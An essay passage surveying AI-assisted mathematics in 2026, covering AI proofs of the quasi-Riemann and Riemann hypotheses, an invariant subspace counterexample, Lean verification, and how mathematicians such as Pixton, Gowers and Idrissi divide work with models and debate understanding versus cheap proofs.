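The new proofs replace $M(x)$ with a weighted sum that has more structure, and the hard part is showing that this sum is small. OpenAI's proof builds its average from cubic theta series, which are highly symmetric functions connected with cubes in arithmetic. It uses two polynomials to detect possible zeros, gets a first boundary at 11/12, then modifies the average to reach 7/8. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives this outline.

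*Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026), a shorter proof of a weaker boundary, makes it easier to see how the last steps fit together. It uses the Gaussian integers. Its author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author improved it. The proof sets two auxiliary lengths to $Y=X^{1/288}$ and $H=X^{65/144}$, and shows that the weighted sum up to $X$, divided by $X$, is at most the sum of three errors, up to negligible factors.

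| Error | As a power of $X$ |
|---|---|
| $XY^4H^{-9/4}$ | $X^{-1/576}$ |
| $Y^{-12/25}$ | $X^{-1/600}$ |
| $H^{-1/8}$ | $X^{-65/1152}$ |

The second error shrinks most slowly, so the weighted sum is at most about $X^{599/600}$. By the same reasoning as in step 4, a function $D$ is then finite to the right of 599/600. $D$ is the product of two factors and $1/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a version of zeta suited to the Gaussian integers. Dividing $D$ by the two factors gives $1/\zeta$, but the result could be infinite where a factor is zero, so the proof also has to show that neither factor is zero in the region. Then $1/\zeta$ is finite there too, and $\zeta$ has no zeros in the strip.

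This chain has very little slack. If $H$ were $X^{64/144}$ instead of $X^{65/144}$, the first error would be $X^{1/72}$, which grows with $X$, and the proof would establish nothing. Guessing plausible exponents doesn't help, because someone has to carry them correctly through every earlier estimate.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had expected a proof of the hypothesis to need new concepts. The proof partly relies on techniques of Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Others quickly built on it. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, used another AI system, AxiomProver, to prove a narrower zero-free strip for every number field and verify the result in Lean. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*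 (2026) lowered the boundary from 0.875 to 0.8748867. All of these boundaries for the ordinary zeta function were obsolete by 20 November.

### The Riemann hypothesis in November

On that day Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude. It covers the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for all Dirichlet $L$-functions. Alpöge had prepared for this problem since his student days, and over several weeks he steered the work toward an analogy with an older proof for a simpler kind of number system. He says that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

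*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), which Axiom Math published nine days later, outlines an argument in which a certain determinant has upper and lower bounds whose main terms agree. The last step, unlike the one in October, needs only a one-sided estimate for a sum over primes.

A simplified version shows why a one-sided bound is enough. Let $\psi(x)$ count the primes and their powers up to $x$, with each power of $p$ counted as $\log p$, so that $\psi(x)$ is close to $x$. Suppose $\psi(x)$ never exceeds $x+Cx^{1/2+\varepsilon}$, for any small $\varepsilon$. Then $g(x)=x+Cx^{1/2+\varepsilon}-\psi(x)$ is never negative. By a theorem of Landau, the integral of $g(x)/x^{s+1}$ must then first break down at a real number as $s$ moves left. A zero of zeta with real part greater than $1/2+\varepsilon$ would also make it break down, but zeta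 has no real zeros between 0 and 1, so it has no zeros with real part greater than $1/2+\varepsilon$.

Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that no human has read the proof's 17 million lines. The case for the proof therefore rests on the kernels that checked it and on the formal statement. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several kernels, two of them formally verified, on an exported copy of the proof that can't execute code, which guards against a malicious file. Separately, Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo and running a second kernel over the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on, with no errors.

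Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. All six kernels that Rubinstein used accepted it. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. So at least 98% of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary, and the original length doesn't show how much deduction the theorem needs. There was still no complete account in ordinary mathematical language in early December, when *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that leaves one arithmetic bound unproved.

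### Five pages in December

On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. An operator on this space is a linear rule that turns each list into another and stretches none by more than a fixed factor. The question is whether every operator maps some closed subspace, other than the zero list alone or the whole space, into itself. For example, the operator that shifts every entry one place to the right and puts a 0 in front does this, because it turns any list that begins with 0 into another list that begins with 0.

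An internal Claude model built an operator on a Hilbert space that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The paper is five pages long, according to *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026). *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean version, which passed three kernels. It also confirmed that the Lean statement is about a Hilbert space, which matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples in the wider class of Banach spaces.

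Unlike the Jacobian counterexample, this one cannot be checked by arithmetic. Showing that the operator works requires ruling out every one of infinitely many closed subspaces, so nearly all of the evidence is in the proof.

### Long deduction or massive search

The Navier–Stokes run best supports the view that these systems search on a huge scale and check the results. Thousands of agents worked at once on both sides of the question, and staff moved resources to whatever was succeeding. The selection of problems and results adds to this impression. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Terence Tao's complaints that companies announce successes but not failures, that costs often stay private, and that outsiders can't tell how much people steered the work. Two days after the October release, Wilton objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how it chose the problems.

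These complaints matter much more for the success rate than for whether a model can carry out a long deduction at all, because a failure on one problem doesn't make the proof of another any shorter or easier. A single long proof that a model found by itself refutes the claim that models can't sustain long deductions, but the 3,600 or so problems with no result count against the claim that they do so dependably.

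The amount of computing used is better evidence for deciding between the two readings. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of times as much, and the zeta theorem, which didn't come from the standard procedure, may also have taken far more.

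These budgets limit how much a model can guess blindly. Suppose a proof has 30 pages, or about 30,000 tokens, and 500 steps. Even with 20 million tokens, the model could write it out only about 670 times. If its errors were independent and it repaired nothing, it would need to get about 98.7% of its steps right to expect one correct draft, and that leaves no tokens for finding the method. A model that repairs its work could manage with a lower rate, but it would have to recognise bad steps, which is part of deduction.

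In August and September the Lean translation came after the argument, so checking each step in Lean probably did not guide the search. Most of the October results had no complete Lean proof at first, and mathematicians found few fatal errors in the first days, although few had looked. The system must therefore have had some way to distinguish good steps from bad ones without a proof assistant. For the Navier–Stokes proof, the agents may have done this by criticizing one another's work, since they exchanged 2.7 million messages and could run code.

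Pagel argues that nobody can solve such problems by brute force, and that the systems work more like a research team that tries strategies in parallel and drops dead ends. That seems right for Navier–Stokes, where the search was large but each attempt was a long piece of reasoning. The Riemann proof is harder to classify, and is weaker evidence about what Claude would have done alone, because Alpöge's judgement was part of the process.

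The models did less well in a controlled test. Of five systems tried on Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 preselected problems, only GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved two. The test isn't a clean measure of deduction, because Bloom chose among problems that earlier AI attempts had left open, and a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while rebuilding standard theorems that Lean's library lacks. The October result also came from a later, unreleased model.

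A run like the one in October, using a published list and recording every attempt, would provide more conclusive evidence. OpenAI released prompts and condensed summaries of the reasoning for only ten of its 372 results.

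## How mathematicians divide the work with models

The proofs of late 2026 came mostly from companies that chose the problems and paid for the computing. In ordinary research, a model does smaller jobs for a mathematician who already has a problem to work on. Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan has twice described which jobs he thinks are worth giving to a model. Pixton (2025) covers August 2025 and Pixton (2026) covers a year later, both under the title *Large Language Models in Math*.

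### What changed in a year

| Task | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code to compute examples | Saves a lot of time | An agent does it from a plain description |
| Literature search | Good at suggesting papers, unreliable at summarising them | The same, still only a starting point |
| Diagrams and formatting | Good, with some fixing by hand | Can format all the slides for a talk |
| Explaining a paper | Unhelpful | Poor, and summaries can be dangerous |
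| Checking a mathematical argument | No use for finding errors in papers | Good at spotting a simple mistake in his own reasoning |
| Proving something hard | Not close to useful | Rarely useful, apart from an occasional observation |

In 2025 Pixton explained the pattern by saying that models help most where a person can easily verify what they produce. He tests code on small cases he has already worked out by hand. He also uses models to find papers when he doesn't know the right keywords. He once suspected that there was a natural vector space whose dimension was the number of spanning trees of a graph. (A spanning tree links all the points without forming a loop, so a triangle has three.) A model suggested a few papers that contained exactly what he wanted. He reads such papers himself because the models' summaries often get details wrong.

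Proofs failed his test in 2025 because any line could contain an error. One model split a problem into odd and even $n$, and in the even case wrote "Since n/2 is odd", which is false for $n=12$.

Suppose a job takes time $T$ by hand, asking a model and checking its answer takes $c$, and the answer is usable with probability $q$. If a failed answer is worthless, using the model takes $c+(1-q)T$ on average, which saves time only when $qT>c$. For a half-hour script that takes five minutes to request and test, and works 90% of the time, the model saves 22 minutes on average. For a lemma that takes two days to prove by hand and one day to check, with a 30% chance that the model's proof is right, it adds 0.4 days on average. If that chance rises to 80%, it saves more than half a day. Models can therefore become useful for proofs either by being right more often or by producing proofs that are quicker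 to check, such as Lean proofs.

The jobs that became worthwhile for Pixton between 2025 and 2026 are mostly ones where $c$ is small. For example, he might half remember that any convex polytope can be cut into simplices without adding new corners, but forget why. In the plane, diagonals from one corner do this for any convex polygon. Or he might believe two statements that seem to contradict each other. He writes out the question, takes a break while the model works for up to three hours, and can then see at a glance whether it has found something simple. Often he finds that writing the question down is enough to settle it. If the model returns a long argument, he may not bother to check it, since he had wanted the model to check his own work.

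Pixton suggested an approach to proving a statement he cared about, and the model produced a proof in four steps. The first step contained a small observation he had missed, but the other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or wrong justifications. He spent a few days on the lemmas before replacing them with a better argument of his own, and he thinks he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

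Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, gives models much more of the work, and sees no reason why a model should be allowed to prove a lemma but not the main theorem. When an argument looks promising, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections save him time, but he doesn't count their agreement as confirmation, because their mistakes overlap. He worries about an unstated extra hypothesis or a theorem applied where it doesn't hold, surrounded by a lot of sensible mathematics.

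A team in NWQuantum's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* found that AI could write large amounts of complex working code very quickly but then get stuck for hours on something as simple as printing the number of the current loop iteration.

### How much time this saves

Pixton doubts that models speed up his research by more than 15% or so. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates a 50% speedup, even though AI often does in minutes what used to take hours.

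If a model makes a share $f$ of the work instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, output per hour rises by a factor of $1/(1-f)$. By this formula, a 15% gain means that models have taken over about 13% of the work, a 50% gain means a third, and a tenfold gain would need 90%. Pixton spends most of the remaining time understanding the mathematics, which depends on how long he has thought about it. dynomight agrees that understanding limits the speed, but suspects that a different way of working could be much faster and still involve a person.

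In an Epoch AI interview recorded before the large proofs of 2026, Daniel Litt said he suspected that people overstate how much models help them because new tools are fun to use. His impression was that better literature search brought a gain of a percent or two. He expected more from using models to try many examples with little effort when each needs a small idea, which an ordinary program can't supply. Terence Tao made a similar point to Quanta Magazine in April, predicting that mathematicians would attack thousands of problems at once and study the results statistically.

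### Two hours with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

The best-documented case of a mathematician handing a whole problem to a model is described in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026). Gowers took his questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson about sumsets. The sumset of a set of $k$ whole numbers contains every sum of two of them, including a number added to itself. For $k=4$, the smallest possible sumset has 7 elements, as for $\{0,1,2,3\}$, and the largest has 10, as for $\{0,1,4,6\}$. In general, every size from $2k-1$ to $k(k+1)/2$ occurs. Nathanson had shown that numbers up to $2^k-1$ suffice for all of these sizes, and asked whether smaller numbers would do.

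After 17 minutes, the model found a construction whose numbers grow only like $k^2$. This is the best possible growth, because about $k^2/2$ different sums have to fit between 0 and twice the largest number. The construction combines an arithmetic progression, which has few different sums, with a Sidon set, in which all the sums are different. Gowers thinks that Nathanson's proof in effect uses the powers of 2 as its Sidon set, while the model used a much denser set of a well-known kind. Gowers checked the model's argument himself.

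He then asked about sums of $h$ numbers, where he expected little. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already worked out which sizes are possible when $k$ is large, but his sets contained numbers that grow exponentially with $k$. The exchange went as follows:

1. After 17 minutes the model claimed a bound that grows like an exponential of roughly $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$. It took another 48 minutes to write this up as a preprint.
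2. Gowers would have had to study Rajagopal's paper to judge it, so he sent the preprint to Nathanson, who forwarded it to Rajagopal. Rajagopal thought it looked correct.
3. Gowers asked for a bound that is polynomial in $k$. After 14 minutes the model was optimistic but listed some technical statements that still needed checking.
4. Gowers told it to check them. It did so in 9 minutes and wrote a second preprint in 32.
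5. Rajagopal read the second preprint and judged it almost certainly correct, in its ideas as well as line by line.

The total for these steps was just under two hours, of which two thirds went on writing the preprints.

Rajagopal explains the idea behind the polynomial bound. His own sets, such as $\{0,1,4,16,64\}$, have a few coinciding sums, such as $4+4+4+4=16+0+0+0$. The proof needs a controlled number of these coincidences, and powers of 4 provide them but soon become huge. The model started from numbers $u_1,\dots,u_r$ with no coincidences among short sums, which can be fairly small, and added 0 and every $4u_i$. Each $u_i$ then gives one coincidence, $u_i+u_i+u_i+u_i=4u_i+0+0+0$, and there are few others. The set $\{0,u_1,u_2,4u_1,4u_2\}$ has two coincidences of this kind, compared with three in $\{0,1,4,16,64\}$, and about half as many is enough for the proof.

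Rajagopal called the model's first improvement a routine modification of his work. He found the polynomial bound original and clever, and said he would have been proud to think of it after a week or two. The bound he worked out from it is $k^{10h^3}$, or $k^{270}$ for $h=3$, which is smaller than $2^k$ only when $k$ exceeds about 3,100. The known lower bound is about $k^h$, so a large gap remains.

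People contributed a lot to the result, though Gowers says, fairly, that his own mathematical input was zero and that his prompts weren't clever. Nathanson posed the problem, and Rajagopal built the framework that the proof follows closely. Through Gowers, Rajagopal also asked whether small numbers could imitate a geometric series, without knowing whether that was possible. A question that precise removes much of the search. He was also probably the person best placed to check the answer.

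Gowers compares the result to a perfectly reasonable chapter of a PhD in combinatorics. He worries about what this means for beginners, because supervisors have traditionally started them on gentle open problems of this kind.

By November people were dividing work on much harder problems in the same way. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a fast new algorithm by Khanna, Putterman and Song for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network. The three credit AI with the main ideas and say their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

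### Choosing questions

People had posed nearly all the famous problems that models settled in 2026, often decades earlier. The record is therefore much stronger evidence about how well models solve problems than about how well they choose them. Pixton says that many of his problems have the form "find a nice description of this object", and that models have more trouble with these than with "prove or disprove" problems. Gowers similarly contrasts combinatorialists, who usually work back from a question, with people in other fields, who often start from a set of related ideas and see where it leads. The second approach requires telling interesting observations from dull ones, and in May it wasn't obvious to him how well models would do this. Systems that propose conjectures have made some progress on it since.

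Tao (2026), writing on Mathstodon in September, called identifying a promising problem "the scarce and precious resource". He pointed out that even a rumour about someone's project can now set off a massive AI effort that solves the problem before the project reaches its full potential. He fears that people will respond by keeping good questions to themselves. Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. Scott Aaronson, who hosted the essay, sees deciding what is interesting as one of the last roles left to people.

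Planning research has become difficult. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard suggested that departments might let job candidates leave future plans out of their research statements.

### Building theory

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis uses one of his own theorems to illustrate what a new theory requires. The theorem was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like" that theorem and finding the concepts that made it easy to express. An AI given the finished statement would not have had to do that part.

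Idrissi, writing in October, had seen little evidence in his own use that models could build a theory over a long stretch or decide which results a paper should be organised around. The August article on Schneier on Security went further, arguing that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. It described AI's successes as recombinations of existing ideas, but granted that choosing the right combination is a kind of creativity. Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected partnerships between people and AI to dominate mathematics for a lot longer.

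Litt gives a reason to think the gap is temporary. He sees nothing special about mathematics that would stop models. He thought the main obstacle was that they couldn't do any task that takes a person six months, which was just as true in other fields. He suggests that a new technique may amount to combining a hundred known things, which requires time, though he was unsure whether time is the only ingredient. He also suspects that the philosophies and analogies mathematicians develop may partly be a way to compress what they have read. He said at the time that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as easy or middling olympiad questions, but the results of 2026 made that description out of date within a year.

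Several of those who say that models lag also expect them to catch up. The guess in the Schneier on Security article is that AI will produce conceptually new mathematics "sooner rather than later". In *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) see good reasons to expect models to keep improving, and propose that mathematicians concentrate on understanding, judgement and communication. In August, Gowers took the lack of a much larger number of results as a sign that models weren't yet better than people at everything. OpenAI's release followed within two months, in October.

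The claim that models lag in theory-building is harder to test than the claim that they couldn't prove theorems. It rests on users' experience, and nobody has a benchmark for it. It also takes years to judge a new framework, so a good one from this autumn might not be recognisable yet.

### Proofs that outrun understanding

Programmers say code has technical debt when it works but is so untidy that every later change takes extra work. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) applies the term to proofs. He argues that understanding is the main purpose of academic mathematics and can't be separated from usefulness, because people who lack understanding don't know which question to ask. He says current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. They often produce ad hoc arguments full of elaborate calculation, which may be correct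 and contain new ideas but are miserable to read.

Cohn's example of a result that nobody could absorb is the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers. Other mathematicians have been unable to follow the proof fully, and Cohn says that even if it is valid, it hasn't had the impact one would hope for. When an AI proof passes Lean, people at least know that the theorem is true. Idrissi thinks this knowledge has value whether or not anyone finds the proof illuminating. But if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still couldn't see why the answer was true, he wouldn't consider the work done.

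Cohn also blames the way mathematicians award credit, since someone who polishes another's discovery gets less of it even if they understand it better. He expected this to change, perhaps quickly, and there were signs of that by November. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These would be zeros of certain relatives of the zeta function, at real numbers very close to 1. Number theorists had tried for decades to rule them out. Within weeks they were posting simpler and simpler versions of the proof, as Quanta Magazine reports:

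- Ben Green of Oxford obtained one that Tao called "particularly elegant" through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model. Green claims no human originality for it.
- Jacob Pescador, Kevin Barreto and Roelof van Dijk used Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to adjust Green's version further. Barreto's fits on three pages, although he was aiming for more elementary methods and not for a short proof.
- Bryce Kerr assembled another. He generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the new ideas, fills in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

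Kerr's method is compatible with Pixton's warning about summaries. A wrong summary does the most harm to a reader who stops there, and Kerr is likely to find the mistake when he works out the details. His method also involves the active work that Cohn says is necessary for a deep understanding.

Models can thus help simplify the results they produce, but the work still takes people's time. Five named mathematicians worked on simplifying this one theorem, and the release contains 372 groups of results. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), Richard DeMillo and Lipton argue that human attention is too limited to sort through so many results, and they call the October release industrial pollution. Their argument goes back to 1979, when they and Alan Perlis wrote that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. In a declaration that Tao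 published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields medallists object that AI companies harm mathematics by solving problems as a benchmark.

András Juhász, who worked on the 2021 knot project, takes the other side in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the aim should be to expand public knowledge, whoever makes the discoveries.

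The disagreement depends partly on whether humans have to be the ones who understand the mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that the relevant mathematicians could do all sorts of new things, some of practical value, if they understood the ideas in all the October results. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy for models to both understand the ideas and apply them.
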